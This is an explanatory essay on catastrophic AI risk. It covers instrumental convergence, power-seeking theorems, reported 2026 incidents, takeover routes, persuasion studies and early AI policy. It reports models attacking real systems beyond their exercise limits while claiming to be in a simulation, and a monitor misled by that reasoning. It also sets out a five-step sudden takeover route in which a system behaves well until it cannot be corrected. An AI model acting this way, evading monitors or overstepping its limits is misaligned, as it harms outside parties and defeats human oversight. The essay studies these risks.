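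This makes Thorstad's conversations with GPT-4o look like weak evidence. A model can give the right moral answer to a direct question and do the opposite in the middle of a long task. Mythos 5 was not the only model with this gap. Six of the seven models in the comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would do harm. These results support only limited conclusions, because the size of the gap depended partly on the wording of the question, and when the researchers added an explicit section telling Mythos 5 not to attack, it obeyed in 22 of 25 runs. An agent with no regard for what people wanted would not have changed its behaviour so much.

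So far, more capable models have not reliably behaved better or worse. In an analysis of cybersecurity tests, UK AISI found that every model sometimes tried to cheat, with no clear trend as models became more capable. It attributed the differences between models largely to how developers had trained them. This is roughly what the orthogonality thesis predicts, though nobody can yet observe whether the thesis holds at much higher levels of ability.

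### Why many goals favour power and survival

A system that translates every book in a library and a system that designs bridges both need electricity and computers, and both have to keep running until they finish. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that agents with very different goals would share intermediate aims of this kind. Bostrom developed the idea in 2012, and it became known as the instrumental convergence thesis. The shared aims usually listed include preserving itself, gaining resources, becoming more capable, and protecting its current goals from change. An agent can pursue these aims without valuing any of them for its own sake.

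Suppose an agent will finish in one of four end states. In one it is permanently off, and in the other three it is still running and doing different things. If the agent's values for the four states are independent random draws from the same distribution, with no ties, each state has a one in four chance of being the best. The agent therefore has a three in four chance of doing better by staying on, even though nobody gave it any special attachment to survival. With 100 end states, one of them shutdown, that chance rises to 99 in 100.

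Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a much more general version in 2021, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They define the power of a state $s$ as

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}\left[V^*(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $R(s)$ is the reward in the present state, and $V^*(s,\gamma)$ is the most reward the agent can collect from there on, with each step counting for $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the rewards the agent might have. The formula gives roughly the reward per step the agent can expect if it acts as well as possible. Suppose the values in the four-state example are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The off state then has a power of 0.5, the average of a single draw. A state from which the agent must choose one of the other three and then stay there has a power of 0.75, the average of the best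 of three draws.

As Thorstad presents their theorem, a state whose possible futures include a copy of another state's futures has at least as much power as that other state under "most" assignments of rewards. Here "most" means that if the rewards in any assignment are shuffled among the states, at least as many shuffles favour the state with more options as favour the other. A second theorem shows that actions that keep more options open tend, in the same sense, to be the best ones, so shutdown, which leaves only one option, is usually a poor choice.

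This does not settle how trained systems behave, because training does not pick values at random. Suppose training halves the value the agent puts on each of the three running states. Half of the time, the value of shutdown is above 0.5, so shutdown is the best option. The other half of the time, all four values lie between 0 and 0.5, and shutdown again has a one in four chance of being best. Overall, shutdown is best 62.5 percent of the time. Training could just as well push the other way, since an agent that switches off halfway through a task usually scores nothing. The theorem also describes agents that choose the best action for a fixed set of rewards, and it isn't obvious that a trained neural network works like that.

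### Thorstad's case against the catastrophic version

Thorstad separates three claims that often go under the one name of instrumental convergence:

- Power and similar things would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- They would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

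Thorstad accepts that power is useful, but objects to the step in Bostrom's 2012 definition from usefulness to likely pursuit. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank, even with no risk of arrest, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law matter too. Almost no one who wants a salary also wants to rule the world. What an agent does about power therefore depends on what else it values, and we can infer little about how much power it wants from the fact that it wants some. Only the claim that an agent would seek enough power to disempower humanity would support a prediction of catastrophe. Thorstad tries to show that the main arguments for this claim fail, not that the claim is false.

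One of these arguments is that developers will deploy misaligned systems, and that these systems will seek power on a catastrophic scale. Thorstad answers that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. To be a threat, a system would have to give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or so much weight to something else that it would accept disempowerment to get it. The examples of the buckets and the hoarded keys fall far short of either condition.

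Thorstad also has three objections to the theorem. The first is that it doesn't show that agents would seek domination, since even an agent that wants to save the whales is better placed when it has more options. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such agents would gather resources at the expense of others. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has argued that getting rid of people might even reduce an agent's options, since it would have fewer agents to interact with.

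Another objection replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that the agent will tend to prefer it to staying in the world. In the four-state example, splitting shutdown into ten states would raise its chance of containing the best state from 1 in 4 to 10 in 13. If real agents would behave this way, adding a Dreamland would be an easy way to make them safe. But if they would recognize that the sheep-counting states are all much the same, the number of states doesn't predict what they would do.

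Thorstad also questions why it matters what an agent would do if its values were shuffled. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Shuffling those numbers could make robbery the preferred option, but that doesn't mean Thorstad came close to becoming a robber, because values learned through upbringing are not assigned at random. Adding blackmail and murder to the possible crimes would not make Thorstad any more likely to commit one. The same could be true of a system that has learned from reasonably good, if imperfect, training.

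Defenders of the argument do not have to show that the theorem can be used to predict what trained systems will do. The version that Thorstad takes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith assumes only that some misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways, which is a much weaker claim than one about a wide range of intelligent agents. One such system might be enough to cause a catastrophe, but defenders would then have to explain why people or other AI systems could not stop it.

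They can also use the bank robbery example against Thorstad. He stays honest because he has other values that outweigh the money, and it is disputed whether a trained system would have such values with enough weight. How much power a system would seek depends on its goal. A system that has to deliver a report by Friday can stop on Friday, but one that has to make a file as safe as possible from loss can always add another backup or guard, so it has no natural stopping point. Catastrophic power-seeking is easy to derive for an agent with an open-ended goal and few other values. Nobody has shown that ordinary training is likely to produce such an agent, and on this point Thorstad is right to ask for evidence about architecture and training rather than general reasoning about goals.

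### What the 2026 incidents show

Anthropic's September assessment is some of the best evidence. It covers four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

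The models went wrong in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed it was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. An unreleased research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, wrongly decided that it was a complete replica, and broke off its attack when it discovered the mistake. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model usually carried on, so its decision to stop may have been luck. Mythos 5's behaviour was the most worrying. While repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation, it published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

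Anthropic at first took such statements more or less at face value and described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but changed its mind after some experiments. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same computer outputs one at a time, without the history of the task, they were much more likely to identify a real system as real. When Anthropic edited the record to make a simulation less plausible, Mythos 5 acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but continued attacking. It stopped only when the evidence against a simulation was unambiguous. Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar pattern in the British incident. They identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real, and all of them were for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas honest confusion ought to produce some mistakes in the other direction.

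The evidence suggests that Mythos 5 was reckless in pursuing its assigned task, not that it had a harmful goal. Anthropic found no sign of aims beyond the exercise, coordination between agents or attempts to evade oversight in its four incidents. Järviniemi and colleagues also think the model was probably trying to complete its task, though they say its motive is difficult to analyse. Opus 4.7 looks more careless than reckless, since hints that nobody had authorised the attack made it much less likely to proceed. This behaviour still counts as misalignment, because the developers wanted models that would complete the exercise within its limits, and these models gave the limits too little weight.

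The incidents only partly support the claim about instrumental convergence. Mythos 5 looked for money, accounts and credentials because they would help with its task, which is a small example of seeking resources as a means to an end. The incidents showed no comparable sign of a drive to survive. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the fourth incident, tried eight times to abandon its task.

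Simulated tests suggest that this behaviour is more than a one-off, but how common it is remains unclear. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, and the other six in 8 percent or fewer. Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, did so in 0.3 percent. This apparent improvement is hard to interpret, because the newer Claude models also suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested, and may have behaved well for that reason. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 percent of runs that the results from its tools were fabricated, so its attacks may be a poor guide to what it would do to real people. All the scenarios were cybersecurity exercises, and nobody knows how far the results apply to other work.

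Biased reasoning also makes such behaviour harder to detect. When Anthropic tested one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the model's talk of a simulation misled it too. It flagged about half when the model's reasoning was removed. This matters for broader claims about safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), covering the period up to July, argued that undetected severe misalignment across all contexts was "very unlikely".

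Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their review was fairly lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though it removed none. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. Their best guess was still that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

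## How the harm could become catastrophic

A misaligned system can do real damage without coming close to causing a catastrophe. After Claude Mythos 5 broke into outside systems, its developer could still investigate what had happened and train a successor. In a catastrophe, people would fail to intervene before the harm reached a whole society.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes two ways the harm from AI could become catastrophic. Under the "decisive" hypothesis, a superintelligent system causes an abrupt event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Under the "accumulative" hypothesis, smaller disruptions weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

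### The sudden route

On the sudden route, one system or many copies of it gain so much power that no government can overrule them. Roughly, this takes five steps:

1. A system has a goal that people would stop it from pursuing, and it understands that they would.
2. It behaves well for as long as they can still correct it.
3. It gains resources that it can use without permission, such as computers outside its developer's control, money, passwords and people willing to help.
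4. It uses them to control something decisive, such as weapons or power grids.
5. It acts faster than people can organise a response.

Step 2 makes this different from an ordinary malfunction, because a system that waits gives no warning. But waiting is also risky for the system, because developers replace their models often and may retrain or retire it before a better moment comes. It might therefore act early, with poor odds of success, and people would learn from the attempt if it failed.

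The system may not need to break out of anything. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano says the most likely catastrophe of this kind is one in which people deploy AI extremely widely, doing most of step 3 themselves, and then many systems fail at the same time.

Several obstacles make such a catastrophe harder to cause. Software can't repair a power station, so a system that got rid of people too early would soon lose its own electricity. It would need capable robots or human helpers, and any helper might become suspicious and report it. It would also have less to seize if utilities and armies are slow to adopt AI.

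Rival AI systems could help people detect and resist an attack, but only if they don't share the attacker's flaws. Suppose five monitoring systems each miss one attack in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all five will miss one attack in 100,000. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, all five will miss one in ten.

### The gradual route

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a route to catastrophe in which no AI system escapes human control or plots against people. It doesn't require a misaligned system, so aligning individual systems better would not be enough to prevent it.

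Their argument starts from the question of why economies and governments serve people at all. Voting and consumer choice are part of the answer, but Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on the fact that these institutions need people in order to function. Firms need workers, and in the United States about 60 percent of national income goes to labour. The workers then spend their wages, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gave them a reason to build schools and extend political rights. If AI can do all of this work more cheaply, the need goes away. The process might run like this:

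1. Firms replace staff with AI, because competitors that insist on close human oversight are slower and more expensive.
2. Wages shrink as a share of income, so people direct a smaller share of spending.
3. Companies that profit from AI use their money to influence laws and public opinion in favour of more replacement.
4. Governments get their revenue from AI profits and their work from AI systems, so they depend less on their citizens' consent.
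5. When people decide to reverse the process, they no longer have the money, force or expertise to do it.

The early stages could look like prosperity. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while labour's share falls from 60 percent to 6 percent. If prices stay the same, total wages buy as much as before, but workers now direct a small part of the economy instead of most of it. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. The disempowerment becomes absolute if AI-run businesses then outbid people for land and energy, so that ordinary people can no longer afford necessities. In one simple model they present, wages rise early in automation and collapse before it is complete, so the clearest warning would come late.

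They expect something similar in culture. Harmful ideologies have always needed living followers, and those that ruined their followers tended to die out. An ideology that AI systems could spread among themselves would not have that limit.

Kasirzadeh imagines a more violent version, set in 2040, in which automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, networks of hacked household devices attack power grids, and fabricated evidence has made public debate almost impossible. Society might survive any one of these problems, but together they leave it too fragile to withstand the next shock.

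Most of the obstacles are weaker here. Lack of physical access hardly matters, since people install the systems themselves. Suspicion offers less protection when each decision is sensible on its own. Rival AI systems may make matters worse, because competition pushes firms to hand over more work. The main obstacles left are slow adoption and deliberate political resistance.

Kulveit and colleagues make a good case that AI would remove one reason for institutions to serve people, but it's less clear that the other reasons would fail. Norway has stayed a democracy despite its large oil revenues, although it still needs its citizens to work and serve in the army. People would also start with the votes to tax AI companies and the legal right to own them. The process probably becomes irreversible only when governments no longer need human police and soldiers, and governments could refuse to automate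 those jobs. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of both gradual accounts, argues that they also share the assumption that AI progress continues without interruption. If progress stalled while people still did a fifth of the work, they would keep some bargaining power.

In deliberate misuse, unlike the other two routes, a person intends the harm and the system carries it out. Better alignment with the user's wishes would make this danger worse. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would give people, and that many who find rogue AI implausible have wrongly dismissed existential risk altogether.

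### The case that the obstacles will hold

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), makes the strongest case for expecting people to stay in control. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect AI to have profound effects, but over decades, and they think people can keep control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

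"AI as Normal Technology" divides the path from laboratory to society into stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, early users try them, and organisations eventually rearrange their work around them. Each stage has its own limits on speed. In slides for a World Bank talk, co-author Arvind Narayanan notes that about 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Adoption is slower still where mistakes can do serious harm. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because letting them learn by crashing would have been too dangerous. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

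On this view, AI does harm when people deploy it, so even a very capable model can do little in a laboratory until somebody gives it access to something outside. Narayanan and Kapoor add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system. A system that improves its own design is still subject to the same laws, and a drug trial takes just as long. This is why they don't think self-improvement would lead to superintelligence.

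Their separate argument about safety is that people can control AI systems without first aligning them, by auditing them before use, monitoring them afterwards, and giving each one access only to what its task requires. They say this "doesn't even seem particularly hard." They also expect people to spend a growing share of their work supervising AI, which would let them keep the decisions that Kulveit and colleagues fear they will give up.

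The AI Futures Project, which expects superintelligence much sooner, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, even if cautious ones such as hospitals move slowly. In its forecast, the most important adopters are AI laboratories, governments and armies. Laboratories face little regulation and already use their own models, and the US Defense Department signed $800 million of contracts with four AI companies in 2025.

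The two sides disagree even about how much people use AI now. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 percent had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. They also report that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1 percent of its users used one on any given day, but that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began to choose the model automatically. A company can evidently remove some barriers to adoption overnight by changing a setting, but it can't change laws or hospital procedures that way.

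To explain the limits of AI control, the AI Futures Project compares ordinary computer security with defending against espionage. Good passwords and spam filters work against ordinary criminals, who have limited resources and no allies inside your software. They are nearly useless against a hostile intelligence service, so spy agencies worry about the loyalty of their own staff as well as the locks. The group accepts that control can work on systems near human ability, and that it might work indefinitely if AI never went much further. A second reply, *ai is not normal technology*, argues that AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but that this doesn't make AI continuous with past technologies.

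Narayanan and Kapoor are persuasive about the economy as a whole, and slow adoption would give people time to notice and resist the gradual route. Their argument is weaker against the sudden route, which needs only a few careless adopters with important powers. Even Anthropic, which knows as much about AI as anyone, left its models online by mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor also don't try to predict what follows the world they describe, and they acknowledge in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

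### Human suspicion and the persuasion experiments

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest, and researchers have partly tested this. The prediction matters for the sudden route, where a system without robots needs human help.

For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, talked with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The elite debaters chose the policies, prepared for about eight hours each and earned bonuses for doing well. AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than these debaters did,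 and they remained less persuasive even after coaching from the AI that had beaten them.

The AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of factual claims predicted persuasion well whether or not the claims were true, and participants mostly could not tell which were false.

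AI was also better than professional canvassers at persuading people to donate. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and canvassers raised it by 7 pence. Five to ten months later, however, AI's effect on policy opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and there was no detectable effect on a later donation decision.

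All these people had agreed to talk with someone who was trying to persuade them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion that people hadn't agreed to. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, it covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. This shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. In another group, a single openly persuasive conversation shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 points.

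Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot can't force anyone into a persuasive conversation. The comparison is a realistic test of what covert persuasion can achieve, and the effect was very small. It doesn't show that a hidden argument is weaker than an open one of the same length, because users who rarely raised the policy would have seen few hidden arguments. Tadepalli reaches a similar conclusion to Velez and colleagues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), finding no evidence that the large effects in studies have carried over to the outside world.

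Rather than a whole electorate, a system trying to seize power might need to persuade only a few people with the right access, some of whom would already be asking it for advice at work. But it would be asking them to risk their jobs or prison, and an experiment in which people donate part of a £1 bonus is a poor test of that. A brief persuasive effect might be enough to get a password, but it wouldn't keep an accomplice loyal for a year. So the experiments weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction without refuting it.

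### Physical access and the biology trial

Making something in a laboratory takes more than knowledge. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied how much AI helps with the rest. They gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks in a laboratory to work on tasks that modelled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025 with their safety classifiers off.

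Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent in the other group, although that difference could be due to chance. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

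This is evidence, though not strong evidence, that the physical obstacle was real in 2025. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models tested are now well over a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. The trial also supplied the equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. For the sudden route, the trial's main limitation is that it studied novices. A misaligned system with money could try to hire trained technicians who didn't know what their work was for. The relevant obstacle would then be that the technicians or their suppliers might become suspicious.

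### Why lawsuits and labour policy would not contain it

Liability law makes companies careful by making them pay for the harm they cause. This works reasonably well for defective cars but badly when the harm could exceed everything the company owns, which economists call the judgment-proof problem.

Suppose a company worth $500 billion can release an AI system now or test it for another six months. Releasing it now would earn an extra $2 billion but carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe that costs $100 trillion, somewhat less than the world economy produces in a year. Testing would remove that risk. The expected harm from early release is $100 billion, so waiting is better for society. But the company can't lose more than $500 billion, so its own expected loss is only $0.5 billion, and releasing the system now gives it an expected gain of $1.5 billion.

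Courts also act only after harm has occurred. Money can't compensate the dead, and if everyone died, no one would be left to bring a case. On the gradual route there may be no defendant, because thousands of firms would each have replaced their staff lawfully.

Supporters of liability can reply that courts don't have to wait for the catastrophe. Suppose the same early release has a 5 percent chance of causing a small accident that reveals the larger danger. If a court then awarded $30 billion in punitive damages, the expected cost to the company would rise by $1.5 billion, enough to cancel its gain from releasing early. The company could afford to pay, so the threat would be credible.

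This could deter a lot of carelessness, but if the accident did $10 million of damage, the award would be 3,000 times the loss. The US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, so large fines set by law might be more practical. Some near misses, like Mythos 5's failed attack on the open-source project, also cause no loss that anyone could claim for. And a system that behaved well until it was sure of winning would produce no near misses.

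Compulsory insurance would put a price on the risk before anything went wrong. But insurers can be judgment-proof too. An insurer with $200 billion in assets can't lose more than that, so in this example it would need to charge only about $0.2 billion for the risk of catastrophe. Insurance might help mainly by letting the insurer refuse cover until the company finished testing, and the insurer would then be acting more like a licensing authority.

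Labour policy addresses part of the gradual route but not the sudden one. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models a version of the gradual route in which people lose their jobs to AI and eventually can't afford to survive. A guaranteed income could prevent that outcome for as long as the government paid it. Retraining would help only while people could still do some work better or more cheaply than AI. Neither would restore the bargaining power people had when their work was needed. People living on a state income could still vote, but they couldn't threaten to strike, and the government would no longer depend on their taxes.

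## What early policy documents said, 2016 to 2019

When governments first took up AI, they wrote many pages about retraining, product safety and liability law, which would do little about the risk of losing control of superintelligent AI. The officials and legislators behind these reports knew about warnings of that risk. Some repeated the warnings in stark terms and then explained why addressing the risk should wait, while others mentioned it only once. Two of the reports, one from Washington and one from London, are dated 12 October 2016.

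### A low priority in Washington

In May 2016 the White House announced a series of public workshops on the benefits and risks of AI, including one on safety and control. It asked for written comments in June and received 161. A subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the executive branch, then produced *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The subcommittee's members came from 27 departments, agencies and White House offices, including the Central Intelligence Agency and the Social Security Administration.

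The introduction discusses superintelligence for about a page, but the four-page executive summary does not mention it. In the cover letter, John Holdren, the president's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the chief technology officer, wrote that machines were "very unlikely" to match or exceed the broad intelligence of humans within 20 years.

The Council saw a "broad chasm" between general AI and the narrow systems of the day, and wrote that decades of attempts to reach general AI by extending narrow systems had made little headway. Each narrow application seemed to need its own methods, so nobody had been able to turn one solution into a general one. The Council agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI would not arrive for at least decades. It gave the range of expert opinion in a footnote as 2030 to centuries away. It also recalled that the AI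 pioneer Herbert Simon had predicted in 1957 that computers would beat people at chess within ten years, but it took forty.

The Council then described the intelligence explosion in much the same terms as Good had. In what it called a dystopian vision, machines that people could neither understand nor control might come to run many critical systems, leaving people "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst." The Council noted that science fiction had long dealt with this scenario and that some influential industry leaders had recently drawn attention to it. It contrasted this with a more positive view, which it said many researchers held, of intelligent systems that work safely as people's helpers and teammates. It also doubted that an explosion was likely, or even possible, but suggested that machine intelligence might still pass the human level and keep rising gradually.

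The verdict was that long-term concerns about superintelligent general AI "should have little impact on current policy." The Council gave two reasons:

- **The same policies would do.** In the near to medium term, the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" whether or not the fears were justified.
- **Present work was the best preparation.** The way to build capacity for the "longer-term speculative risks" was to attack the milder risks already visible in security, privacy and safety, and to invest in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

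The first reason, that governments should adopt much the same policies for now whether or not superintelligence is a real danger, is stronger than a claim about priorities. It implies that a government could be completely wrong about superintelligence and lose almost nothing for years. The estimate that general AI was decades away does not appear in the paragraph that states the conclusion, but it makes both reasons much easier to accept.

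The Council nevertheless said that prudence required "some attention" to the possibility that harmful superintelligence might one day exist, although this should not be the main driver of AI policy. In practice, attention meant mostly research and watching for signs. In a later chapter of the report, the Council suggested that the government could watch for general AI through repeated surveys of experts, prediction markets and analysis of trends in publications and patents. *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, a commentary that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) posted soon after the report came out, quotes this chapter at length. The Council also cited a survey of AI researchers in which 80 percent expected human-level general AI eventually and half gave it at least even odds by 2040. These results are hard to reconcile with the cover letter's claim that such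 AI was "very unlikely" within 20 years.

Researchers at the workshops had proposed three kinds of milestone:

- One system could handle a widening range of loosely structured tasks. An example would be a robot as good as a person at all routine housecleaning.
- One method could take over work that had needed several different ones.
- Researchers could solve a specific technical problem. They most often named transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned on one task to others.

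The Council did not set out what the government should do if one of these milestones arrived.

President Barack Obama said much the same in an interview with the magazine *Wired*, which MIRI also quotes. He thought general AI was still a reasonably long way off and had told his national security team to worry more about nearer threats. But he also saw "some prudence in thinking about benchmarks" that would show general intelligence was approaching. If it ever came, in three or five decades, he thought a later generation would be able to "see it coming and figure it out."

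The Council's position was in line with academic opinion. A month earlier, a panel convened by Stanford University had published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016), the first report of a planned hundred-year study of AI. The panel found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. The Council cited the panel's work for the history of the field.

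### What the White House had heard

The 161 responses included both sides of the argument, and MIRI published a selection of those that dealt with safety and the long term. The two main professional societies in that selection were sceptical. Stephen Smith, for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), wrote that most AI researchers doubted the prospects of superintelligence as Bostrom's book had presented it. He wrote that the success of programs such as AlphaGo had misled people into thinking AI already had general, human-level intelligence, and that research should not suffer because of "false perceptions of threat". Sven Koenig, for the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), complained that the media gave too much space to science fiction and to the opinions of "celebrity non-experts". Koenig wrote that most experts thought superintelligence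 was decades away and might never arrive.

Koenig worried about exaggeration in both directions. People who overrated AI might use it carelessly where it wasn't good enough, and their disappointment could then turn into a backlash against research. This is also a safety argument, but about machines that are less capable than people think.

Business and free-market groups went further. Tim Day, for the US Chamber of Commerce, argued that AI "operates within the parameters that humans permit" and that fears of rogue AI rested on the idea that machines could become sentient. He said the real danger was people who used AI harmfully, by mistake or on purpose. Ryan Hagemann, for the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, wrote that AI was "unlikely to herald the end times". He argued that nobody could quantify the risk of a runaway malevolent AI, so officials should not talk about it as if it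 were known to exist. Doomsday scenarios, in his view, belonged in novels and "high-school debate clubs". He added that private developers were already thinking about the more serious implications, and gave the example of OpenAI, which he described as a nonprofit with no need to make money.

The organisations that took superintelligence seriously mostly wrote about research. Bostrom, for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, listed four topics that were ready for funding:

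- **Scalable oversight:** how to keep a system behaving as intended when people can give it little or no feedback.
- **Interruptibility:** how to remove a system's incentive to resist being stopped, so that people can halt even a very capable one in an emergency.
- **Reward hacking:** how to stop a system from taking its objective too literally and finding destructive shortcuts to it.
- **Value learning:** how a system could work out what people want without being told directly, even though people are not perfectly rational.

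On sentience, Nate Soares of MIRI said that researchers feared misaligned systems that would pursue their programmed goals "all too well", and that this had little to do with films in which machines become conscious and rebel. The Chamber had therefore rebutted an argument that MIRI was not making. Andrew Critch, also of MIRI, thought that machine learning researchers needed more of the habits of computer security, where people spend much of their time trying to break into their own systems. Data science often progresses fastest when people build something and see what happens, but Critch did not want anyone to build a superintelligent machine that way.

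Anthony Aguirre, on behalf of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that funds work on catastrophic risks, argued that when people try to write down what they care about, they leave out much of it because they take it for granted. He also argued that as systems become more effective, the pressure for efficiency will push people to depend on them and hand over control, an early sketch of the gradual route to catastrophe. Aguirre asked for more public money for safety research, since companies and most academic groups had little reason to pay for it.

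People outside these institutes were also concerned about the long term. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI suggested that public funding could help researchers learn to align AI with its users' values before serious problems appeared. Google and its sister company X endorsed *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper written that year by researchers at Google and elsewhere, which treats failures such as reward hacking as ordinary engineering problems. Manuel Beltran of Boeing wrote that the benefits of narrow AI were self-evident, but that general AI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences". Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, recalled Good's estimate of what an ultraintelligent machine would be worth. Good had started from a figure of £100 billion for the economist John Maynard Keynes's value to the economy, and guessed that the machine might be worth a million times as much. He added that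 "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the effect could be enormously good or enormously bad.

These groups' requests differed less than their opinions of superintelligence. The sceptical AAAI wanted the government to fund a new discipline of AI safety engineering, because it saw losing control of an AI system as no different from losing control of any other autonomous machine. It warned that AI can make decisions faster, and on a larger scale, than people can monitor, as had already happened in high-speed financial trading. It therefore suggested that the government consider limiting speed and scale in some settings. In MIRI's selection, none of the three worried institutes proposed anything as close to a restriction on AI.

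MIRI was one of the organisations most alarmed about superintelligence, and now expects human extinction if anyone builds it with anything like current methods, but in 2016 it advised against regulation. Soares recommended incentives for developers to cooperate rather than race each other, but opposed "broad regulatory interventions" because experts were very uncertain about the future of AI, and because AI research could save lives and solve social problems in the near term. Soares wanted technical research on safety and control instead. When the Council's report came out in October 2016, MIRI supported its decision to wait on regulation, calling the result very promising and the recommendations on general AI "reasonable".

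### Too soon to regulate

The British report of the same day, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), came from legislators, not officials. They had opened an inquiry after the government failed to produce even a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. They wrote that policymakers tend to examine new technologies too late to influence them much, and hoped their own inquiry was "soon enough to be productive and late enough to be relevant."

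The committee dealt with superintelligence in one paragraph of the introduction. It noted that people still disagreed about when general AI might arrive, or whether it was possible at all. It then quoted a version of the 2014 warning by Stephen Hawking and three colleagues, who had written that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be a mistake, and "potentially our worst mistake ever". The committee neither endorsed nor disputed the warning. The next paragraph is about the difference between robotics and AI, and the report then turns to productivity, jobs and skills.

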